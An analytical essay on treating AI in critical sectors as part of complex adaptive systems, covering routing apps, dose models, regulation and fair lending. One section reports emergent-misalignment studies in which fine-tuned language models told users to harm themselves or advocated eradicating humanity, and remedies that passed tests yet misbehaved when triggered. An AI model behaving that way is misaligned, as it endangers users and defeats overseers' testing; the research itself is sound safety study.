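# Complex adaptive systems as a way to analyse the ethical risks of AI in critical sectors

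## What complex adaptive systems and ethical risk are

A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Economies, ecosystems and immune systems are the usual examples. Several authors now apply the idea to artificial intelligence in hospitals, police forces, banks, power grids and armies, where people and rules adjust to the software. They claim that such a system can harm or wrong people even when every component meets its specification, because the problem arises from how the components respond to one another. If so, inspecting the components one at a time would miss it.

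### From Simon to the Santa Fe Institute

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) contains the description of complex systems that later authors still quote. It gives no formal definition, but roughly describes them as systems with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is then more than the sum of its parts, in the practical sense that its behaviour is hard to infer even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction.

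Simon's main interest was hierarchy, the tendency of complex systems to contain subsystems that have subsystems of their own. He illustrated its advantage with two watchmakers, who each make watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora first makes stable blocks of about ten parts, then joins the blocks, so he loses only the block in his hands when he is interrupted. Simon calculated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. The parable is about how complex forms evolve, but it also applies to failure, because a disturbance in one block tends to stay there when the blocks hold together on their own.

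Adaptation became central to the study of complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico that grew out of discussions among senior scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to *Conception to birth*, John German's history of the institute, its first full-scale workshop was a two-week meeting on complex adaptive systems in the summer of 1986. Events in that period attracted the computer scientist John Holland, among others. In 1987 ten economists and ten of the institute's scientists met to discuss the economy as an evolving adaptive system. John Reed of the bank Citicorp paid for the meeting because he wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its losses in Latin America.

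Holland wrote in 1993 that the institute put economies, immune systems, embryos and computer networks under one name to express an intuition that general principles govern them all. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) gives a more concrete definition: systems with large numbers of components, or "agents", that interact and adapt or learn. Many agents send and receive signals at the same time, and each responds to the signals it receives through rules of the form "if this, then that". Agents also combine their rules into reusable blocks, so they can handle a new situation without a rule made specially for it.

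Finally, agents revise their rules, mostly in ways that improve their performance. Holland stressed how hard this is, since rewards come late and carry little information about what earned them. A chess player who wins, for example, has to work out for herself which early move made the win possible. Holland also concluded that scientists need to study the interactions between agents in their own right, and not just add up the behaviour of the parts, as they often do. When agents respond conditionally and keep changing their rules, the system rarely settles into a steady state that anyone could solve for.

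### Drivers who follow the same advice

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a traffic example. Suppose that 1,000 commuters can reach a bridge by a motorway or by a side street. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every hundred cars on it. The side street takes 10 minutes plus four minutes for every hundred cars. At first everyone uses the motorway, and the trip takes 30 minutes. Then a navigation app shows that the side street is empty and takes 10 minutes. A driver who switches alone saves about 20 minutes, but if all 1,000 switch at once, the trip takes 50 minutes, 20 more than before.

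The *parts* of a system are the units whose behaviour one chooses to follow, here the drivers, the app and, later, the town that controls the street. *Interaction* means that what one part does changes conditions for another, as when a car slows the cars behind it. *Nonlinearity* means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. A diversion that saves one driver 20 minutes saves nobody any time when a thousand drivers take it. *Emergence* means that interaction produces behaviour in the whole system that no part has alone. The jam in the side street is emergent because no single driver could produce it. Traffic theorists build this into their models. In *When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?* (2024), each traveller minimises his own delay and adds a negligible amount to everyone else's.

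*Feedback* occurs when a system's output alters its own later input. The app's advice changes which roads drivers take, which changes the travel times the app uses to compute its next advice. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models this loop with some drivers following live recommendations and the rest keeping to fixed preferences, and examines how the recommendations can make the network less efficient. Delay in the loop makes the problem worse because travel times describe the roads as they were before drivers received the information, so too many drivers switch. According to *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020), researchers first found this "overreaction" in mathematical models and simulations, and later in real networks with routing apps.

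The swings may die down. In the example, travel times level out at 26 minutes, with 600 cars on the motorway and 400 in the side street, and every commuter's trip is four minutes shorter than before the app. But better information can fail to help even the people who have it. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) describes conditions under which drivers who learn of additional roads face more congestion than before.

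The people who live on the side street gain nothing from the four minutes that commuters save. Something similar happened in Leonia, New Jersey, a small town near the George Washington Bridge, where apps routed commuters through residential streets when the main roads filled. One woman said in CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps* that she sometimes needed 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway. The town responded with restrictions. Within months these had pushed traffic back to the main roads, as the public broadcaster BTPM (2018) reported, and nearby Weehawken followed with similar rules.

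*Adaptation* is a lasting change in behaviour in response to experience. Leonia adapted when it changed its rules, and Weehawken adapted when it copied them. Drivers adapt too. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* cites data suggesting that people care more about the shortest travel time once they use routing apps. *Path dependence* means that a system's present state depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Two towns with the same streets and traffic may have different rules today because commuters found one of them first.

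### Complicated, complex and adaptive

An aircraft engine has thousands of parts, but it is complicated rather than complex. Engineers can take it apart, measure the pieces and predict fairly well how the assembled engine will run. Air traffic is complex because it includes pilots, controllers, airlines and rules, and a delay at one airport changes what crews and controllers do at another. The distinction depends on what one counts as part of the system, since an engine in service also depends on mechanics who work under time pressure and airlines that revise their maintenance schedules. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, describes a similar division in the field's history. The older systems tradition studied tightly organised systems such as organisms, companies and machines, whereas research on complex adaptive systems tends to study looser ones such as ecologies and markets.

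A system can be complex without adapting. Weather has many interacting parts, feedback and large effects from small causes, but air does not change its behaviour based on experience, and a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains. Traders in a market do respond to forecasts, and if enough of them believe that prices will fall, they sell, which pushes prices down. A meteorologist can test a model against decades of observations because the physics stayed the same throughout. Old market data are a less reliable test, because they record traders who had not yet seen the model and who may act differently once they have.

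### Is the term too loose to test?

Complex systems have no single agreed definition. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed existing definitions in *What is a complex system?* and found no concise one that all disciplines accept. They also argued that some commonly cited features are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Measuring complexity* (2019) gives a stricter scheme, which separates the conditions for complexity (many elements, many interactions, disorder, openness to the environment, feedback) from its products, such as nonlinearity and self-organisation. Under this scheme, a complex system must meet all the conditions and exhibit at least one product.

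Even the subject's founders at Santa Fe defined "complex adaptive system" differently. In a 1997 interview, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who helped to found the institute, said that such a system takes in data about itself and the world, compresses the regularities into a "schema", uses the schema to predict or act, and revises or replaces it in light of the results (Web of Stories, *Competition among different schemata*). In science the schema is a theory, and in biological evolution it is the genotype. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that Holland called these systems adaptive agents (Web of Stories, *Complex adaptive systems*). A single learner that counts as a whole system for Gell-Mann is therefore one component of a system for Holland. Gell-Mann's examples included neural networks, so whether an AI model qualifies by itself depends partly on whose definition one adopts.

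One objection to this looseness is that if almost any arrangement of people and machines counts as a complex adaptive system, no observation could show that someone has misapplied the label. Simon acknowledged a version of this objection at the start of his paper, writing that one might well doubt whether such different systems share any nontrivial properties, and that an analogy between them can rest on superficial likeness.

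Holland replied that biology has advanced rapidly without a sharp definition of "life" or "species". That is fair up to a point, but biologists explain an epidemic by identifying the pathogen and tracing how it spreads, not by pointing out that it is alive. Holland also thought that the study of complex adaptive systems needed rigorous models.

A working test for a complex adaptive system is to name its parts, say what each responds to and how experience changes that response, and show a system-level effect that the parts do not show alone. Leonia passes this test. The engine also has a system-level effect, since no single blade produces thrust, but it fails because experience does not change how its parts respond. Apart from wear, their responses to heat and pressure stay as the designers measured them.

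The test can also exclude cases that seem at first to fit. Suppose a hospital's triage software underrates the needs of one group of patients from its first day because its training records understated them. A tester could find the error by feeding the software one patient's record at a time, without involving any doctor or manager. The fault is serious, but explaining it doesn't require the theory of complex adaptive systems.

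Choosing the parts remains a matter of judgement. Simon conceded that where one stops dividing a system is somewhat arbitrary, and a poor choice can spoil an analysis. Gell-Mann criticised a pollution model in which people who fell ill from exhaust fumes began to buy a cleaner, more expensive car. He objected that real people would let others buy it until a government used a tax break to equalise the prices, and the model had no government in it. An analyst of medical AI could make the same mistake by including the software and the doctors but leaving out the insurer.

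### Ethical risk

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, treat an AI system as a *sociotechnical system*, which comprises the technology, the people who affect it or are affected by it ("stakeholders"), and the institutions that determine how people use it. They define an *ethical risk* as any risk associated with an AI system that may lead stakeholders to fail in their ethical responsibilities to other stakeholders.

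Their analysis identifies who makes decisions about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. One person may have all three roles. The worrying case is when people are exposed to a risk but have no say in it, because they then depend on the choices of others and are open to what republican political theorists call domination. Leonia's residents were in something like this position. The app's makers chose how it would pick routes, commuters benefited, and the residents got the traffic. Officials in other small towns wanted the apps to keep to highways and main roads. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*, nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the algorithms choose a route.

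Ethical risk covers wrongs as well as harms. A reckless driver who hits nobody has arguably wronged the people he endangered without harming them. Douglas and colleagues therefore criticise a British standard for robots that defines ethical risk by the probability of "ethical harm", because this definition emphasises consequences and can overlook violations of people's rights.

Safety risk is narrower. It concerns the chance of injury or damage and how bad the damage would be. The EU's AI Act defines risk in general as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Legal risk is exposure to claims for compensation or to findings that someone has broken the law. The categories overlap, and a self-driving taxi that runs over a pedestrian probably involves all of them. But residents can lose much of the use of their own road even when an app works exactly as designed and drivers use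 the public street lawfully and without a crash. In that case, a safety engineer and a lawyer could both find nothing to report.

The definition that Douglas and colleagues propose requires somebody to fail in a responsibility. This is awkward for complex systems, because when harm comes from many reasonable choices acting on one another, there may be no such person. Douglas and colleagues do hold decision-makers responsible for the risks that their decisions impose on others, and an app's makers could have asked what happens on side streets. That answer is less convincing where nobody could have foreseen the effect. A wider definition covers those cases by treating ethical risk as the possibility that a system wrongs or harms people, or distributes harm unjustly, whether or not it malfunctions.

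### Critical sectors

A *critical sector* is one whose failure endangers life, rights, security or the economy. Healthcare, energy, water, transport, finance, policing and defence all qualify. The AI Act comes close to providing an official list, but it classifies uses of AI instead of sectors. Douglas and colleagues summarise its high-risk uses as including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, access to essential services, the administration of justice and law enforcement. Their summary doesn't mention defence, but defence meets the definition above.

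Two reasons to single these sectors out are their stakes and their connections. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply Simon's description to AI systems, their development and the settings in which they operate. They imagine a faulty AI controller at a wastewater plant releasing untreated effluent, which damages human health and marine life far from the plant. They add that AI in closed settings with few connections probably poses less severe risks. Sectors also differ in how far mistakes can be corrected. A commuter who loses 20 minutes to bad advice can take the motorway the next day, but a patient treated too late may have no later chance to recover.

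## How AI differs from conventional software

Suppose a hospital wants software that suggests the dose of a drug. A programmer can write a rule, such as 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 1.5 mg if the patient is frail. Alternatively, developers can train a model to reproduce thousands of past prescriptions. Both programs take a patient's details and suggest a dose, and a doctor may not notice which kind she is using. They differ in how they arrive at the dose, how a correction for one patient affects the doses for others, what a test on some patients shows about the rest, and what can change after the hospital installs them.

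In conventional software, behaviour comes from instructions that somebody wrote. Early AI worked this way too. As Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, recount, researchers long encoded knowledge by hand, and the shift towards learning patterns from data came with statistical machine learning in the 1990s. A trained model contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*, of which a large language model has billions. Training measures the model's error on a batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it:

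$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the error and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L shows how the error would change if each parameter were changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so the program may have no line that deals with frail patients.

Correcting an AI model's answers for one group can also change its answers for others. For example, a dose model might have a single parameter, the number of milligrams per kilogram, which training has set at 2. If frail patients are getting too much, the developers might train the model further on records of frail patients. If this lowers the parameter to 1.8, a healthy patient who weighs 80 kg will get 144 mg instead of 160 mg. In a conventional program with a separate rule for frail patients, the developers would edit that rule, and the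 healthy patient would still get 160 mg. A real AI model has enough parameters to treat the two groups differently, but it still uses the same parameters for many kinds of input, and nothing in the training step prevents its answers from changing for patients who are missing from the new data.

Testing also reveals more about a conventional program than about a trained model. A tester who has read the program's code knows that it applies the same rule to all frail patients, so she can check a few cases at extreme body weights and infer how it will handle the rest. If a trained model gets 970 of 1,000 test patients right, she learns something about how it handles similar patients, but little about how it handles kinds of patients missing from the sample. The 30 errors might also all fall on one group.

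A conventional program changes after release only when someone installs a new version. Many trained AI models are also *locked*, meaning that their parameters do not change while they are in use, but others continue to learn. The EU's AI Act allows for both, defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (current text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

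Large conventional systems also surprise their makers. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off in 1996 because engineers had reused guidance code from Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a faster trajectory, and one measurement became too large for the space that the old code reserved for it. The code had met its specification for years but failed when its surroundings changed, which is the kind of failure that complexity theorists warn about. Investigators traced the fault to a single conversion, which engineers could repair without worrying that they would alter how the rocket steered in other conditions. When developers correct a fault in an AI model by training it further, they may also change how it behaves in other situations.

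### A narrow change with broad effects

The one-parameter dose model is highly simplified, but experiments on language models show something similar. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security vulnerability. The requests did not ask for insecure code.

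The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley's team called the effect *emergent misalignment*. "Emergent" here means that the behaviour appeared without anyone training for it, a looser sense than complexity theorists give the word.

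*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes two comparison models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither showed the effect. The second result suggests that the damage depends on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who has not asked for it, rather than on the code alone.

The model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still high for a model whose only additional training was on code.

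Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training somewhat, so they fine-tuned each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the results. One prompt was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

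GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure training in all four models it compared. The results are compatible, since the two Qwen models in that comparison have 235 and 397 billion parameters. The evidence supports the limited claim that a narrow change can have distant effects in large models but does not in many smaller ones.

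Emergent misalignment also appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it while the model still learned at least 90% of the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. A developer can often prevent it, but only by checking behaviour with no obvious connection to the task, because coding scores alone would not show when to stop.

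Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning a model on bad code can make it behave harmfully in other areas. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find patterns that had grown stronger. Amplifying one of these, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They also found that the training data need not involve code. A model they trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. On this account, the model has already learned from ordinary text what malicious characters are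 like, and examples of bad code strengthen the whole character. *Follow the Gradient* cites an argument that training would favour a general disposition to do harm because it is a more stable solution, with lower error, than a disposition to do harm only in code.

Others locate the cause in the intentions that the training data imply, or in the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues observe that each account rests on its own mix of data and models, so nobody can yet test one against another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments produced misalignment, but the results depended on details such as answer length. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but when the researchers evened out the answer lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is reason for caution about Wang and colleagues'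 finding that 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the effect. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a particular context triggered them.

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning does not spread arbitrarily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps to predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. Developers may one day know where to look for misalignment. For now, a hospital that fine-tunes a large model to assign billing codes cannot assume that the model's medical advice is unchanged just because its billing codes are accurate.

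### Randomness, opacity, complexity and adaptation

People often call AI unpredictable, which can refer to at least four properties: randomness, opacity, complexity and adaptation. A system is *random* if the same input can produce different outputs, and *opaque* if nobody can tell from its workings why it produced a particular output. A system can have any of the four properties without the others.

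Non-determinism and self-learning are separate properties, although the defence systems engineer David Short treats them as the same thing in an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so its outputs vary even while its parameters stay fixed. A program that adjusts its parameters after every customer by a fixed formula is self-learning but deterministic, because the same history of customers always leads to the same behaviour.

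A deterministic program can also be unpredictable. Shen and colleagues cite Edward Lorenz's 1963 work on deterministic systems in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails. A program that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) shows the same effect. After thirteen rounds, a starting value of 0.2 gives about 0.0002, while 0.2001 gives about 0.74. Anyone can read this program in full, and it involves no chance or learning, yet someone who knows the starting number only to three decimal places cannot forecast the result.

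An opaque model can behave consistently. A locked model that reads X-rays may have millions of parameters that no radiologist can interpret, but it can still give the same answer to the same image for years.

*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) conflates several of these properties. The Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, of which Sanyal is a member, published the working paper without endorsing it. The paper describes AI as fundamentally unpredictable and non-deterministic, and criticises the EU for assuming that anyone can classify risks in a non-deterministic system. However, a non-deterministic system can have well-understood risks, as a roulette wheel does for a casino. The criticism is much stronger if it rests on adaptation, where the risks change because the system and its users keep responding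 to each other.

Testers can run a random system a thousand times to see how widely its outputs vary, but those runs are weak evidence of how the system will behave next month if it keeps learning.

### Where adaptation happens

Developers change a model when they train or update it. A system can also change in use, either by continuing to adjust its parameters (*online learning*) or by storing information and consulting it later. Even when the model stays the same, people and organisations can change how they work with it. These changes can occur together.

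| System | Training and updates | In use | People and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | No learning | No change | A household may change its habits |
| Locked diagnostic model | Learns before each release | No change | Doctors, managers and insurers may adjust |
| Recommender that keeps learning | Learns before release | Parameters follow users' choices | Users' preferences may shift |
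| AI agent with memory | Core model learns before each release | Stored notes alter later actions | Colleagues may hand over tasks or drop checks |

The thermostat has feedback but does not adapt. It turns the heating on at 19 degrees, the room warms up, and it turns the heating off when it measures 21 degrees. It follows the same rule on the thousandth day as on the first. A thermostat that learned when the family comes home would belong elsewhere in the table.

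A recommender system and its users adapt to each other. Kolt and colleagues describe how such systems respond to users' selections with similar content, which reinforces the preferences behind those selections. Freezing the model to test it would stop the model's adaptation but not the users'.

An *AI agent* is software that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as search engines or ordering systems. Shen and colleagues describe how the software around the underlying model now gives agents persistent memory and reusable skills. Suppose an agent that orders supplies for a hospital records that one supplier delivers late. The next week it reads the note and orders from another supplier. The agent has adapted even though its language model is locked, meaning that the model's parameters have not changed. Certifying that the model is locked is therefore not enough to show that the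 product will behave next year as it did in testing, because its behaviour also depends on what the agent has recorded since then.

### Which system is complex and adaptive?

Sanyal and colleagues treat AI itself as the complex adaptive system. They compare it to a brain whose neurons change their connections. The agents in their account are individual algorithms, which revise both their actions and the rules behind them. In their example, a separate search algorithm chooses the settings for a facial recognition program. If the search develops unexpectedly, the recognition program may turn out very different.

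A neural network fits the description of a complex adaptive system during training, when experience changes all its parameters and the adjustment to each depends on the current values of the others. Once developers fix the parameters, the network no longer adapts to experience, but it may still be complex because its parts still interact.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, treats AI systems as components of complex adaptive sociotechnical systems, which also include users, institutions, markets and the regulations themselves. Discrimination, for example, can arise from the way a model interacts with data practices, institutional incentives and user behaviour, even if none of these is a problem on its own. One heading in the paper is inconsistent with this view because it calls AI itself a complex adaptive system. But the text under that heading is mostly about companies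 that learn to work around rules, which fits the view of AI as one component.

Kolt and colleagues also include the development of AI systems in their analysis, so it covers cases that a study of one model or one hospital would miss. For instance, workers hired to label training data sometimes have other AI models do the work, so the errors of existing models can enter new ones. Kolt and colleagues also cite emergent misalignment as a sign that safety failures in seemingly unrelated uses of a model may be connected. The disadvantage of including development is that some claims about it don't apply to the finished product. Kolt and colleagues argue that new abilities may appear unexpectedly as developers build larger models, but this doesn't mean that a particular locked model will acquire new abilities while in use in a hospital.

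I doubt that one system boundary is right for every purpose, but the choice seems easier when the analyst starts from a particular harm. To explain emergent misalignment, she must include the model, its earlier training and the new data, but can leave out the users. To explain why a diagnostic service got worse while its software stayed the same, she must include doctors and managers. Most of the harms that people worry about in critical sectors look more like the diagnostic case, so Paz's boundary is usually the most useful.

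A locked AI model does not adapt, so the model by itself is complicated rather than complex, but the people who use it can change how they work. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to flag suspicious scans, and it misses five in every hundred cancers. At first, radiologists read every scan carefully and catch four of those five. After a year of good results, they spend less time on scans without a flag, a manager cuts the evening shift, and the radiologists catch only two of the five. The service now misses three cancers in a hundred instead of one, although the model's parameters have not changed. Testing the model alone would miss this decline, because its score would be the same in both years.

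The sceptic can reply that a reliable blood test might make doctors careless too. I think that's also correct, and it means that a locked model does not make a hospital into a complex adaptive system. The hospital was one already, because its staff respond to one another and learn. The model gives them something new to respond to. To judge whether they respond in a harmful way, an analyst needs evidence of how people in that sector behave.

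### How regulators treat models that change

Regulators assess a product at one point in time and then have to decide when changes have made it a different product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through *predetermined change control plans*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer should describe its planned changes, how it will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA issued the guidance in December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

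The maker of the scan-reading model might plan to retrain it every six months on new images and release each new version only if it still finds 95% of cancers in a fixed set of test scans. The maker would probably have to apply again if it later wanted the model to read children's scans too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

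The AI Act has a similar concept, the *substantial modification*. Its current text defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems), and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations if the system remains high-risk. A hospital that retrains a high-risk model it has bought could therefore take on those obligations.

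Article 15(4) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. This requirement does not cover a locked model, which stops learning before deployment, even if doctors' responses to it shape the records used to train its successor.

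These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months (to 2 December 2027) for the uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement, and by 12 months (to 2 August 2028) for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The content of Article 15 seems unchanged. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposed changes to the timetable left the obligations in Articles 9 to 15 as they were.

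Both regimes rely on the maker to predict adaptation. This is reasonable for scheduled retraining, where the maker controls the data and the date. It is harder to apply to an agent whose notes accumulate differently in every hospital, and it mostly leaves out adaptation by the people around a locked model. The AI Act partly addresses how those people adapt. Organisations must monitor the high-risk systems they use. Public bodies and certain private ones must also assess the effect of many Annex III systems on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe which of their processes the system will serve and how they will oversee it, and update this information when it changes. But the assessment duty does not cover Annex III's critical infrastructure systems, or medical devices such as the scan-reading model, so a hospital could cut its evening shift without having to revise an assessment.

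## Why ethical requirements are hard to fix in advance

Engineers who want software to behave ethically usually decide at design time what that means. They write rules or priorities into the program, or choose an ethical theory for it to follow, and then test whether it complies. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that this is unrealistic for software that monitors its surroundings and changes its own behaviour while in use. The general argument has three premises:

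1. Testers can verify a requirement before release only for situations that someone can describe at that time.
2. Adaptation changes those situations, and can also change what a chosen measure stands for.
3. What words such as "fair" require depends on the context and on whom the system affects.

If all three are true, it seems that no fixed list of requirements written at design time can guarantee ethical behaviour.

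### What a check before release can cover

Some ethical rules can be checked thoroughly in advance. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, have experts write rules that link the facts of a case to a level of ethical risk, and the level of risk to an action. A care robot, for instance, might have a rule to call a nurse if the patient's distress and the risk of harm are both high. The rules are "fuzzy" because "high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Dyoub and Lisi turn the rules into a network and search it for incompleteness, inconsistency, circularity and redundancy. If two rules together require the robot to call a nurse and a third forbids it under the same conditions, the search finds the contradiction before the robot is used with patients.

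A set of rules can pass all four checks and still be wrong. The check for incompleteness finds only rules that depend on a condition no other rule supplies, or that lead to a conclusion no other rule uses. It cannot find a kind of patient the experts forgot, because no rule mentions such patients.

Conventional software has the same problem, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 showed, so the first premise is no special reason to worry about adaptive systems.

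Advance checks can cover unforeseen situations when a requirement concerns only a program's output. For example, if a program replaces any dose above 200 mg with 200 mg, an engineer can prove from the code that it will never recommend more, even for patients nobody imagined. Advance checks are much weaker when the requirement concerns what happens to people afterwards, because that depends on facts outside the program.

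### How a fair lending rule can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules for lenders improve the position of the groups they protect. In their model a bank uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan, and the loan then changes the borrower's score. Their simulations assume that repayment raises the score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. If a borrower repays with probability *p*, the expected change is

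$$75p - 150(1 - p) = 225p - 150$$

A borrower's score doesn't change on average when *p*, the chance of repaying, is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. This threshold applies to individual borrowers. A group's average score falls only if its weaker borrowers lose more points in total than its stronger ones gain.

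A bank that cares only about profit would normally stop lending before it reached that threshold. If a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so everyone it accepts can expect a higher score. Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, such a bank never lowers a group's average score if the ratio of the loss from default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. Here the ratios are four to one for the bank and two to one for the borrower.

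Now suppose that the bank must approve the same share of applicants in two groups, a rule called *demographic parity*. Group A has 100 applicants, 20 with a 90% chance of repaying and 80 with a 50% chance. Group B has 1,000 applicants, 600 with a 90% chance and 400 with a 50% chance. Without the rule, the bank would accept only the 90% applicants, or 20% of A and 60% of B. To comply, it could reject 400 of the 90% applicants in B or lend at a loss to 40 of the 50% applicants in A. Lending to the 40 costs less, so the bank approves 60% of each group. Group A's average score then falls by 4.5 points, when it would have risen by 10.5 without the rule, but an auditor comparing approval rates that day would find full compliance.

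Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal approval rates did not lower the average when the ratio was ten to one, which makes a bank more cautious with everybody. They also tested *equality of opportunity*, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group's applicants who would repay a loan. This rule did not lower the average at either ratio.

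The simulation used real credit scores with assumed changes to them, and it covered only one round of lending. An average credit score is also a narrow measure of how people are doing. About 20 of the 40 extra borrowers in group A would repay, and some might have used the loan to buy a car to get to work.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the scores of people the bank refuses. Liu and colleagues assume that these scores stay the same. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the model and, in several experiments, lowers an applicant's score by 50 points after a refusal. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying then loses 37.5 points on average with a loan and 50 without one. With that change, the equal-approval rule in the example would leave group A's average score five points higher than the bank's preferred policy would.

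The rule's effect also depends on how many points a borrower gains by repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues also try rewards of 37.5 and 150 points. At 37.5, a loan can be expected to raise a borrower's score only if her chance of repaying is above 80%, while at 150 the threshold falls to 50%. A designer who does not know these numbers cannot tell whether the rule will help or harm the group.

### Later studies of lending

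Later studies often reach more favourable conclusions about fairness rules. Valdrighi and colleagues let a bank give fairness a weight between 0 (only the bank's losses count) and 1 (only fairness counts). In one version, a policy is fairer if it refuses fewer applicants in whichever group it refuses most. With the original score changes of 75 and 150 points, for any weight below about 0.19, some higher weight did at least as well after deployment for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for at least one of them. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580. The bank loses little on an applicant just below its break-even point, and if she repays, her higher score makes her a better customer next time.

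When Valdrighi and colleagues defined fairness as equal refusal rates, the bank no longer benefited from considering it, and its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. Under this definition, the bank could also reduce the gap in refusal rates by refusing more white applicants, who are the majority.

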